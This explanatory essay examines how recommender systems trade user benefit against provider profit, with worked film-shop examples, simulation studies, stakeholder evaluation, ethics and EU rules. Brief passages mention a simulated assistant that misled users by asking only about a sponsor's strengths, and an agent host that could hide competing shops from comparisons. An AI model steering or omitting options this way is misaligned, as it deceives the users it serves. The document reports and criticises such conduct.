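Most providers have more than one purpose. The film shop wants to make money and wants customers to enjoy what they rent, but only one film can go at the top of the list. Film A has the best taste match, 4.6, and earns an expected €0.20 each time the shop shows it. Film D has a taste match of 3.4 but earns €0.36. To choose between them, the shop can add the two scores, set a minimum for one while maximising the other, or re-order a list it has already made.

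### Adding the scores

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

score = taste match + *w* × expected margin

The weight *w* is the number of rating points the shop will give up for one more euro. Film A ranks first until *w* passes 1.2 / 0.16 = 7.5. Above that, film D ranks first, and the user gets a film rated 1.2 points lower so that the shop can earn another 16 cents.

A weighted sum takes both aims into account for every item and is quick to calculate. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes how Pinterest, a site for collecting and sharing images, uses one. For each request, a model scores about 2,000 candidates separately for outcomes such as clicks and saves, and a weighted sum turns these predictions into one ranking.

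However, the scores may be on scales that can't be compared. With *w* at 1 and the margin in euros, A beats D by 4.80 to 3.76. If the margin is in cents and *w* is still 1, D beats A by 39.4 to 24.6.

Designers often rescale each score to run from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best. With equal weights, A then beats D by 1.43 to 1.14. Now suppose the shop adds a seventh film with a taste match of 2.0 and an expected margin of €0.10. The new film cannot come first, but it widens the range of taste scores, so the gap in taste between A and D counts for less and D wins by 1.54 to 1.43.

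Even with sensible scales, someone has to justify the weight. A weight of 7.5 means a rating point is worth about 13 cents to the shop, and it's hard to say why it shouldn't be 5 or 50. *ReAlign* (2026) describes a system whose weights are "manually specified" to reflect business importance. According to the Pinterest paper, many companies choose weights through offline analysis and repeated live trials, then apply them to everyone for long periods. A trial can show that a new weight brings more saves and fewer clicks, but not how many clicks a save is worth.

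The effects of a weight can also be hard to predict. *Uncertain Multi-Objective Recommendation via Orthogonal Meta-Learning Enhanced Bayesian Optimization* (2025) tried five values between 0.1 and 10 for the weights on diversity and fairness and found no reliable relationship between the weights and the results. One aim can interfere with another. *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (2026) gives the example of a service whose push for purchases may lead users to follow fewer accounts.

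### Setting a floor

The shop could instead show the most profitable film whose taste match is above a minimum, or floor:

| Minimum taste match | Films that qualify | Film shown | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | A, C | C | €0.216 |
| 3.5 | A, B, C, E | B | €0.220 |
| 3.4 | A, B, C, D, E | D | €0.360 |

A floor is easy to explain and check, and the shop doesn't have to decide what a rating point is worth in euros. But taste doesn't affect the ranking of items above the floor. With a floor of 4.0, the user gets C instead of A and loses half a point of taste so that the shop can earn 1.6 cents more. No weighted sum would put C first, because C overtakes A only when *w* passes 31, and by then D is far ahead of both.

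A floor is also less reliable when the estimates it applies to are uncertain. Film C's taste match of 4.1 has a likely error of 0.4, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is below the floor of 4.0. In a large catalogue, many films just above the floor will be there because the shop has overrated them. The shop could subtract the likely error before applying the floor, which would leave C at 3.7 and A at 4.3, so only A would qualify.

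Das, Mathieu and Ricketts (2009), in *Maximizing profit using recommender systems*, set the floor on trust. In their model, a shop displays a rating for each item, and customers trust the ratings as long as they are similar enough to the customers' own. The similarity measure, called the Dice coefficient, is:

similarity = 2 × sum of (true rating × displayed rating) / (sum of true ratings² + sum of displayed ratings²)

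They calculate that with a floor of 0.9, the shop can earn at least 22 per cent more than by displaying honest ratings. They argue that customers wouldn't notice small distortions, since people asked to rate the same item twice often give different answers.

But a similarity of 0.9 allows large distortions. A shop that displayed every three-star film as 4.5 stars would score 0.92. Part of the extra profit comes from this kind of inflation, because customers in the main version of the model buy more of everything when all ratings go up. The solution divides every true rating by 0.9 before adding anything for profit, so a five-star film would appear with more than 5.5 stars. Das and colleagues did not test this on customers, and they assume that the shop already knows the true ratings.

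A ranking can use both floors and weights. *ACT* (2025) describes a system in which people set minimums, called guardrails, for several measures, and software tries many combinations of weights. The software keeps the smallest weights that meet every guardrail and repeats the search regularly, for example daily, in case users' behaviour has changed. The company then has to justify its guardrails instead of its weights, which is probably easier.

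### Re-ordering a finished list

In the third procedure, the shop makes a list that matches the user's taste and then reorders it. *A survey on multi-objective recommender systems* (Jannach and Abdollahpouri, 2023) calls this probably the most common way to balance competing aims. The procedure works with any recommender, without retraining the model.

If the shop keeps the three films that best match the user's taste and sorts them by expected margin, the order becomes B, C, A. A suits the user best but comes last, though the shop gains only two cents by putting B first. All three are still reasonable matches, which limits the harm. But the length of the first list matters as much as a floor would. If the shop keeps five films, D is included and ranks first. And for a user with only one good match in the catalogue, a list of fixed length would include several poor ones.

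A provider can also limit how much of the list it re-orders. One method in the review by De Biasio and colleagues caps the number of sponsored items each user sees. Jannach and Abdollahpouri describe a user study by Azaria and colleagues in which two methods of re-ordering films markedly increased profit with no measurable drop in satisfaction, though, as with the trust experiments, there may have been a small drop.

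Jannach and Abdollahpouri conclude that the main difficulty in practice is deciding on the right balance between purposes, and that several departments of a company may have to agree on it.

### When good advice pays

The calculations so far cover a single visit. Suppose a user who sees films like A makes ten visits in all. The shop earns 10 × €0.20 = €2.00. With films like D, it needs 2.00 / 0.36 = 5.6 visits to earn the same. If poor suggestions would reduce the user's visits below that, the shop earns more with films like A.

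A user with a 90 per cent chance of returning after each visit makes ten visits on average, and a user with an 82 per cent chance makes 5.6. Showing A is therefore more profitable than showing D if D would lower the chance of returning by more than eight percentage points.

This reasoning underlies the claim that the interests of users and providers converge in the long run. It holds only if users notice poor advice. If D has no effect on their visits, the shop earns €3.60 over ten visits and has no reason to change.

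Users must also be able to leave. A shop with no competitors can annoy its customers and keep most of them.

The provider must also be patient. Suppose D lowers the chance of returning to 80 per cent, so the user makes five visits on average and the shop earns €1.80 in total. A is still the better choice, but D earns more at first. If the user decides once a month whether to come back, A's total doesn't overtake D's until the 22nd month. Jannach and Abdollahpouri report that companies' trials last from a few weeks to several months, so a trial would favour D.

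Even when all three conditions hold, the user's and the provider's interests align only partly. If D lowered the chance of returning to 85 per cent, the user would notice and visit less, but the shop would still earn €2.40 from D. A patient provider avoids only recommendations that cost it more in lost visits than they bring in.

*A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that companies increasingly aim for long-term satisfaction and retention because a large and loyal user base offers more potential for future revenue. A company with that motive may treat users well while it is growing, then put more weight on profit once they find it hard to leave.

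The benefits of ranking for retention are also hard to detect. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a live experiment on a job-matching platform where users with too few matches were more likely to leave. The platform added a small bonus to the ranking scores of users at risk of leaving. Fewer users left, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### A thousand rounds of recommendations

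Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach (2022), in *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems*, simulated how profit and trust develop over a longer period. They gave 610 simulated consumers the tastes of real MovieLens users and offered each of them ten films a round for 1,000 rounds. The 9,742 films had random profits between 0 and 5, averaging 2.5. The provider ranked films by a weighted sum:

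score = weight × predicted rating + (1 − weight) × profit

In each round, a consumer's chance of accepting a film equaled their trust. A film increased trust if it was among the best quarter of those the consumer hadn't seen, and reduced trust otherwise. Large surprises affected trust more than small ones.

| Ranking | Weight on predicted rating | Total profit compared with taste only |
|---|---|---|
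| Taste only | 1 | – |
| Mostly taste | 0.9 | about +20% |
| Balanced | 0.5 | about +20% |
| Profit only | 0 | about −26% |

The profit-only and balanced rankings earned the most at first, but trust and sales then fell. The two mixtures finished with similar totals, but trust was much lower under the balanced ranking, so that ranking would probably have fallen behind in a longer simulation. It did fall behind when consumers were satisfied only with the best 5 per cent of films.

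In other simulations, consumers could also see on social media how satisfied others were with the provider. The mostly-taste ranking still earned about 20 per cent more than taste alone, while the balanced ranking earned 15 per cent more when consumers gave slight attention to others' opinions and 9 per cent more when they gave them a lot. Ghanem and colleagues conclude that social media reinforces the effects of good and bad advice. The profit-only results don't fit this conclusion neatly, with losses of 26 per cent without social media, 8 per cent with slight attention to it and 17 per cent with a lot.

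The simulation largely assumes the conditions for convergence. Consumers judge each film against everything else they could have watched, so they always notice poor advice. They can't leave for a competitor, but they can buy less, which has a similar effect on profit. The simulation also runs for 1,000 rounds, which is a long time for a provider to wait.

The random profits probably make the two mixtures look better than they are, as they did in Jannach and Adomavicius's simulation, so the 20 per cent gain might shrink or disappear in practice. The simulation gives a good reason not to rank by profit alone, but a real shop shouldn't copy the weight of 0.9.

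### What sets the weight

A provider's business model largely determines which scores go into the sum. Luo and colleagues report, for example, that the weights used by the short-video platform that ran the bedtime campaign follow the company's business goals.

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe how YouTube changed its main target from clicks to viewing time in about 2011 and 2012. Clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, so the change could help viewers. Longer sessions also let YouTube show more advertisements. YouTube may have had both reasons, and the change alone doesn't show how it would have chosen if the two aims had conflicted. The same paper cites an audit in which Amazon's recommenders favoured Amazon's own brands over comparable products from other companies.

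Competition affects the weight because it makes it easier for users to leave. If another film shop is one click away, the first shop may lose many more visits by showing D. A weight on margin can also change what sellers do. De Biasio and colleagues warn that sellers may raise their prices if a platform favours high-margin items.

Comparing shops takes time, so many people don't do it. Software that compares shops for them could make it easier to notice poor advice and leave a poor shop.

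### Agents that compare platforms

*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which each user has such an agent. The agent asks several platforms for a recommendation, and each platform offers one item and states its relevance on a scale from 0 to 1. Platforms can exaggerate the relevance without penalty.

If the agent believes what it is told, every platform may as well claim a relevance of 1. No platform can gain by being more honest on its own, because the agent would choose it less often. The agent can't tell the offers apart, so it picks at random. Suppose three platforms offer items truly worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. A random choice is worth 0.6 on average, so a user who already used the second platform would have done better without the agent.

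Zheng and colleagues therefore let the agent keep a record of how much each platform has exaggerated. After the user tries an item, the agent learns its true value and adjusts the record:

new correction = old correction + 0.2 × (claimed value − true value − old correction)

If a platform claims a value of 1 for items worth 0.7, the correction is 0.06 after the first item and 0.108 after the second, and it approaches 0.3. The agent subtracts the correction from the platform's next claim. It can eventually rank the platforms well even if they never report honestly.

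The agent learns only about platforms it has chosen, and the number of choices it needs grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In an extreme case, the user's original platform is worth 0.5, one new platform is worth 1 and 30 others are worth nothing, but all of them claim to be worth 1. Over the first 16 choices, the user gets less than 0.1 on average, even though one of the new platforms is better than the original.

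In the main simulation, 128 users made 4,096 choices each while the platforms learned how much to exaggerate. On a scale from 0 to 1, users with record-keeping agents ended up 0.048 better off on average than if they had stayed with their original platform, though about a third were worse off. After only 64 choices, which is about two months for someone who asks for one recommendation a day, the average user was also worse off.

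In a second simulation, Zheng and colleagues divided products from Amazon among invented platforms. Keeping records worked better than believing every claim, but it had no clear advantage over staying with one platform. The platforms' best offers were more alike, so the user had less to gain from comparing them. When the researchers estimated the products' value from customer ratings instead of similarity to past purchases, the average gain became positive.

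Real agents would face further difficulties. The model's agent learns the exact value of everything the user tries, whereas real services struggle to find out whether people were glad they watched a film. The model's platforms also benefit from delivering value and have no sponsors or profit margins to consider. On the other hand, agents might learn faster if they shared records, but the model keeps each user's records separate.

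### Whether platforms will let agents in

The model also assumes that every platform will answer the agent. Gamba and colleagues doubt that users can rely on this, based on the history of ad blockers, recommender systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters.

Ad blockers are their clearest example. Volunteers maintained public lists of what to block, and anyone who disagreed could make their own version. Google then redesigned how extensions work in Chrome and limited the number and complexity of the rules they could use, citing security and performance. The lists survived, but Chrome could no longer run them in full. Firefox kept the older system, and the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully there.

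Spam filtering gave users cleaner inboxes, but they lost influence over the filters. Early blocklists had fairly open criteria, and people argued about them in public. Large email providers later replaced them with private classifiers trained on data that outsiders didn't have. Recommender systems never had an open period. A browser extension can re-sort a feed, but it has no access to the candidates that the platform left out.

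Gamba and colleagues conclude that users keep a say in such systems when outsiders can get the information they need without the platform's help, they can run their own software, and there is a formal way to challenge the rules.

They then apply these conditions to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside services. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The standard is public and anyone can propose changes. But a board of large companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, controls the foundation's budget and membership rules. Groups representing users have no formal role. Anyone can run their own agent, but most people use one hosted by a provider, which decides which services the agent can reach.

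The four historical cases show how platforms could restrict agents, but they are too few to show how likely this is. The researchers also judge the outcome by whether users can challenge the rules, but in the spam case users lost that ability and still got a better service. The risk is more direct in shopping. If the company that hosts an agent also earns commission from certain shops, it can leave those shops' competitors out of the comparison, and the agent's records of exaggeration won't reveal the omission.

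## Judging whether a recommendation was good, and for whom

An AI agent that leaves a shop out of its comparison may serve its user well but lose the shop a sale. To judge the recommendation, an evaluator has to work out whom it affected, what each party wanted from it, and how each fared. The evaluator can then ask whether one party's gain justified another's loss.

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar four-stage procedure. The evaluator identifies the parties, finds out what each one values, chooses metrics for those values and, if an overall verdict is needed, combines the metrics. A provider can use this procedure to audit its system without changing what the system ranks for.

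### Naming the parties

Besides the user, the supplier and the provider, Burke and colleagues include others with a stake in recommendations. Songwriters earn royalties when a service recommends someone else's recording of their song. Children receive the books that their teacher found through a recommender. On a job site, a government agency may be responsible for preventing discrimination in hiring, and the provider may have to meet its requirements.

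They advise starting with the provider, which usually knows the most about who uses the system and who supplies the items. The judge then interviews users and suppliers until new interviews stop revealing new goals. A value such as recognition is too vague to measure, so the judge turns it into a goal, such as building an audience, and then into a metric. For a musician on a streaming service, they suggest:

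audience score = new listeners who finished a recommended song / existing regular listeners

A singer with 200 regular listeners and 30 such new ones scores 0.15, while a star with a million regular listeners and 20,000 new ones scores only 0.02 but needs the exposure less. Burke and colleagues point out that a high score doesn't guarantee a growing audience, since the new listeners may never play the singer again. The score also counts people who would have found the song anyway, so it can overstate what the recommender achieved.

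The people affected should also check that each metric measures what matters to them. This may be hard to arrange, because earlier research found that practitioners seldom have much freedom to consult widely. A provider can also skew the results by choosing whom to invite. Burke and colleagues used hypothetical examples and didn't try the procedure on a working service.

### A test with several winners

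A test at TV 2, a Norwegian streaming service, shows how much the verdict can depend on the metric. In *Evaluating Sequential Recommendations in the Wild*, Klimashevskaia, Alvsvåg and colleagues (2025) studied the three suggestions that appear when a film or the last available episode of a series ends. For ten days in May 2024, one randomly chosen group of users got suggestions from matrix factorisation, and the other got them from a sequence model that relied heavily on what the user had just watched. New users had no history, so both systems showed them whatever had been most popular in the previous 15 minutes.

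The researchers had first tried both models on old data. They gave a model 1 point if the next title a person watched was its first suggestion, 1/2 if it was the second, 1/3 if it was the third, and nothing otherwise. The sequence model averaged 0.20 and matrix factorisation 0.005, a fortyfold difference. The live results were much closer:

| | Matrix factorisation | Sequence model | Most popular titles (new users) |
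|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 100 showings | 1.73 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| Clicks that led to at least 3 minutes of viewing | 30.6% | 33.6% | 24.6% |
| Clicks that led to watching at least half | 24.2% | 26.7% | 19.2% |
| Share of the catalogue recommended | 10.7% | 9.1% | 1.9% |

The popular titles got the most clicks and the least viewing per click. But new users may watch less whatever a service shows them, so it is fairer to compare the two models with each other. Matrix factorisation got about 5 per cent more clicks, while a click on the sequence model's suggestions was 10 per cent more likely to lead to watching at least half of the title. Klimashevskaia and colleagues prefer the sequence model because TV 2 cares mainly about viewing time.

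Its advantage shrinks if every showing counts, including those that nobody clicked. For each 10,000 showings, the number of titles that people watched at least half of was:

- matrix factorisation: 173 × 0.242 = 42
- sequence model: 165 × 0.267 = 44

With roughly 850,000 showings across the two groups, a difference this small could be due to chance. The makers of lesser-known programmes also had reason to prefer matrix factorisation, which recommended more of the catalogue and concentrated less on a few titles. The researchers didn't ask viewers whether they were glad they had watched the programmes, so it isn't clear which model served viewers better.

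### Ruling out the worst trades

Measuring each party's interest separately can sometimes settle a comparison without weighing one interest against the other. Burke and colleagues mention the Pareto frontier, the set of options that nobody can improve on for one party without making another worse off. In the film shop, suppose that taste match measures the user's interest and expected margin measures the shop's. Film A scores higher than E and F on both, so the shop would need another reason to show either of them, such as what it would learn from showing F. Films B, C and D stay on the frontier with A because each has a higher expected margin than A.

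The result changes if we measure the user's interest by the expected rating after watching. Film C then beats film A, with a rating of 4.5 against 3.6 and an expected €0.216 against €0.20. Neither the user nor the provider now has a reason to choose film A, even though it best matched the user's taste.

The frontier doesn't show which of C and D is better, because the user benefits more from C and the shop from D. Burke and colleagues suggest that experts could compare pairs of results and software could learn from their judgements. The software would then reproduce whatever trade-off the experts made between the user's benefit and the shop's.

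A good average can also hide serious losses for some users. In the simulation of agents that compared platforms, the average user gained but about a third were left worse off, so Burke and colleagues recommend looking at subgroups and individuals too.

### Harms and rights

Metrics show how well people fared, but a recommender can also wrong people in ways that don't appear in their results. Milano and colleagues therefore sort ethical problems by whether a system harms someone's interests or breaches their rights, and by whether it does so immediately or exposes them to a risk:

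| | Immediate | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | An inaccurate recommendation | A live trial that may give some users a worse version |
| Rights | Unfair treatment | Poor security that may leak sensitive data |

Exposing someone to a risk can be wrong even if nothing bad happens. A doctor who treats a patient negligently wrongs them even if the patient recovers. Likewise, a service that leaves its users' viewing records unprotected wrongs them even if nobody steals the records.

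The distinction between interests and rights affects the last step of the procedure. A large enough benefit to other people may justify a small loss to someone's interests, such as being shown a dull exploratory video on Facebook Watch. But people usually think of rights as limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a benefit. Anyone judging a recommendation should therefore check for breaches of rights before weighing gains against losses, because extra advertising revenue would not excuse secretly working out who has a certain illness.

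Much research leaves this check out. Milano and colleagues find that researchers who study recommenders involving several parties reason as welfare economists do, judging an action by how well it satisfies everyone's preferences. Milano and colleagues take the same approach because designers find consequences easier to build into software, but they say they don't necessarily endorse it.

Counting several parties' interests has the advantage of making the provider's interests visible. Online shops often recommend little-known products over popular ones that, by the shop's own estimates, suit the user better. If only the user's interests count, this is simply a bias. Milano and colleagues argue that a shop with a large catalogue may have a legitimate interest in selling products that would otherwise hardly sell, and that this interest should be an explicit part of the recommender's objective.

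This seems right, but making a profit is also a legitimate interest. Legitimacy alone therefore doesn't determine how poor a match a shop may recommend, or what it may let the user believe about its reasons for the recommendation.

### Who counts, and for how much

In *Evaluating recommender systems*, Milano identifies two problems with judging recommenders by their consequences. The individuation problem is that the parties represented in the software may not be the real ones. The aggregation problem is that there may be no neutral way to compare their interests.

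A family sharing one account and a person with separate accounts for work and home are both examples of the individuation problem. The choice of groups can also lead to double counting. Shoppers may individually prefer the cheapest product and ignore its packaging, yet collectively want less waste. If the judge adds up the interests of "users" and "society", the same people count twice. Putting each person in only one group would avoid this but hide the conflict between what people want as shoppers and as citizens.

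Milano and colleagues reply that systems designed only for users also have to deal with shared accounts and badly chosen groups. They accept that nobody can list everyone a recommendation might affect, since recommending a song could eventually change what is in fashion. Whoever judges a recommendation should therefore say whom they counted and why, so that others can challenge the choice. This is reasonable, but a provider that makes its own list will be tempted to leave out people who would complain.

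The aggregation problem arises because a viewer's benefit may be measured in rating points, an artist's in new listeners and a shop's in euros. Milano and colleagues reply that serving only the user doesn't avoid the comparison. In practice, the provider's interests still affect recommendations through unannounced adjustments, such as the preference for little-known products. Like the film shop's weight on margin, such an adjustment implies how much one party's interests count relative to another's.

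A payment rule can have the same effect. Milano and colleagues describe how Spotify pooled its subscribers' money and divided it among artists by number of streams, which critics in 2019 considered unfair to niche musicians. Suppose two subscribers pay €10 each, and all of it goes to artists. One plays a star's tracks 90 times and the other plays a folk singer's tracks 10 times. The folk singer receives:

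10 / 100 × €20 = €2

If the service's recommendations led the first subscriber to play the star another 100 times, the folk singer's income from the service would fall by half, to €1. The drop would result from recommendations to someone who had never played the folk singer's music, and no measure of either subscriber's satisfaction would reveal the loss.

Milano concludes that the judge should take the viewpoint of a social planner. In economics, this is an imaginary decision-maker who considers everyone's interests and looks for the best arrangement overall. This viewpoint is useful because it stops any party from judging its own case. But a planner still has to decide how much weight to give listeners' enjoyment relative to artists' income. In practice, the provider is the organisation closest to the planner's position, and it has its own profits at stake.

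### What is good for a user

Even if only the user mattered, anyone judging a recommendation would need some idea of what makes a person's life go well. Philosophers disagree about this, and their main theories correspond roughly to different ways of ranking.

According to desire theories, people do well when they get what they want, which fits ranking by long-term taste. On other theories, only good experiences matter. The expected rating after watching comes closer to measuring those, though a high rating may also reflect pride in having finished a difficult film. On objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and health, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. No column in the film shop's table measures goods of this kind.

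Someone who chooses a harrowing documentary from their recommendations may get what they wanted, have a miserable evening and learn a great deal. Desire and objective-list theories would count the recommendation as a success, but a theory based on experience probably wouldn't.

Rodriguez and Watkins proposed a "eudaimonic" recommender (from the Greek word for flourishing) that would help people find satisfaction through deep engagement with the world. Milano and colleagues consider it impractical for now, partly because philosophers haven't settled what a good life is after thousands of years. A provider that chose an answer for everyone would also risk being paternalistic.

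The theories often agree. A film that someone wants to see, enjoys and learns from is good for them under any of the theories. When the theories conflict, the user's considered judgement is probably the best guide a provider has, despite the gap between what people say they want and what they choose. But that judgement depends on good information, which is a problem when the provider benefits from the user's misunderstanding.

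### When a provider's purpose is wrongful

Jannach and Adomavicius describe a shop that uses its recommender to steer customers towards high-margin products that still match their tastes reasonably well. Customers may assume that these products are the most relevant or the most popular, and therefore safe choices, so they may repeatedly buy less suitable products. Jannach and Adomavicius see a risk that customers will eventually become dissatisfied, and suggest balancing profit against the loss of accuracy.

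That is good commercial advice, but it doesn't show whether the shop has done anything wrong. If customers never found out, they might stay satisfied.

Whether the shop leaves its customers worse off depends on what the recommendation is compared with. Uğurel and Yabe propose two alternative tests for recommending a place to visit. One requires a high enough probability that the trip will be better than not going at all. The other requires that the person's expected regret, compared with their best alternative, is small. They describe this alternative as something the person would have found independently, but their formula uses the best of all available options, which few people would find.

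Suppose that, after paying the rental price, a user gets €1 of benefit from film D. They would have got €2 from film A and €0.50 from the film they would have found by themselves:

| Comparison | Benefit of the alternative | Effect of recommending D |
|---|---|---|
| Watching nothing | €0 | +€1.00 |
| The film the user would have found | €0.50 | +€0.50 |
| The best film for the user | €2.00 | −€1.00 |

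The most natural test of harm is what would have happened without the recommendation, and by that test the shop has helped this user. Similarly, the telecommunications company's most profitable film order served viewers at least as well as several common kinds of list. If the shop had to match the best film every time, nearly every recommendation would count as harmful. Comparing a recommendation with watching nothing is too lenient, because almost any tolerable film would pass.

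Steering people to high-margin products doesn't always harm them, and a recommendation can harm someone without mistreating them. For example, a shop that honestly misjudges a customer's taste may waste their evening.

A stronger objection is that the shop misleads its customers. Burke and colleagues note that many services use headings such as "Recommended for you", which emphasise the user's interests. If the shop puts film D under that heading because of its margin, the heading gives the user a false idea of why the film is there. The shop profits from the mistake even if the user enjoys the film. The user also loses the chance to decide how much to trust the suggestion.

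A shop that labels a film "Recommended for you" is claiming that the film suits the user. A supermarket makes no such claim by putting chocolate beside the till, and few people think the chocolate is there for their benefit. Users may know that the shop wants to make money, but the label can still mislead them. Listing the same film under "This week's promotions" would mislead far fewer people. The objection is therefore to falsely presenting products the shop wants to sell as the user's best matches, and it applies equally to little-known products, even though wanting to sell them may be legitimate.

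A provider can also mislead people without saying anything false, as Li's simulated assistant did by asking only about the sponsor's strength.

The remaining objection is that a provider can influence a user's choice in a way that bypasses their judgement. This objection can't apply to every influence on people's choices, since something has to appear at the top of the screen.

The objection is more convincing when the influence works only because users don't notice it or can't easily resist it. A feed designed to keep people scrolling after they have had enough is a clear example, even if it doesn't misrepresent any post. The videos in which celebrities asked people to go to bed were different, because they openly gave viewers a reason to stop and left the decision to them. Secretly filtering someone's feed to improve their character would also bypass their choice, so the objection applies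 even when the intentions are good.

The shoppers in Jannach and Adomavicius's example use their judgement to compare the products and choose what looks safe, but they do so under a false belief that the shop has encouraged. The best reason to call the shop's conduct wrongful is therefore that it misleads them.

### Whether disclosure is enough

If the wrong lies in misleading people, telling them the truth should correct it, provided they have the information when they are choosing and understand what it implies. In the ebook experiment, the "Sponsored" labels were visible throughout the conversation but had little measurable effect on what people picked.

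Most disclosures are harder to find. Burke and colleagues found a statement at the bottom of Spotify's page about recommendations that "commercial considerations", such as the cost of content, may influence them in some cases. They consider even this much disclosure rare in the industry. Listeners can learn from it that some suggestions may serve Spotify's interests, but not which ones. In the film shop, a note beside film D with the words "We earn more from this film" would be much more useful.

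Disclosure does less to address the other objections. A user who knows that a feed is designed to be hard to leave may still find it hard to leave. Someone with only one shop to use gains little from learning that it favours expensive products.

Relying on disclosure also gives users more work. Milano and colleagues warn that user controls can shift responsibility onto people who have control in theory but can't manage every setting. The most expert users then get the best protection. But regulators, journalists and competing shops can also read disclosures, so a statement that hardly any customer reads may still discourage a provider from doing something it would be embarrassed to admit.

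### What European Union law requires

The main rule is Article 27 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). It requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, "in plain and intelligible language". The explanation must cover at least the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing the main parameters. Very large platforms must also offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) describe the act as the first supranational regulation on the transparency and controllability of recommenders.

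If profit margin is one of the most significant criteria behind a marketplace's recommendations, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires the marketplace to say so. But the article doesn't require it to publish the exact weight or mark the products that margin has moved up the list. In *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*, Budzinski and Karg (2022) criticise the act for responding to distorted competition and ideological bias mainly with transparency duties.

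Article 27 also covers only online platforms, which store and publish material supplied by others. A marketplace or a social network is a platform, but a shop that sells only its own stock, like the film shop, generally isn't.

Such a shop still has to follow the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)*, which dates from 2005 and applies to traders generally. Since May 2022, the directive has banned search results that don't disclose paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. That ban wouldn't apply to a shop that favours its own high-margin products, because nobody has paid for their position. The directive's general ban on misleading practices might apply if "Recommended for you" led an average customer to rent a film they wouldn't otherwise have rented.

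Suppliers also have an interest in knowing the criteria. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the EU created the ranking rules in its Platform-to-Business Regulation purely to protect businesses that sell through platforms.

These rules may soon change. The European Commission announced a proposed Digital Fairness Act in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026), published on 11 November. The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. This would cover the film shop. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements.

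The proposal would go beyond disclosure by banning some designs, which could help address the objection that a service bypasses people's choices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal would confirm that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". A feed could then break the rules by misleading people into staying, even if it sold them nothing.

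In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes parts of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it, and as drafted it would apply only 12 months after entering into force.
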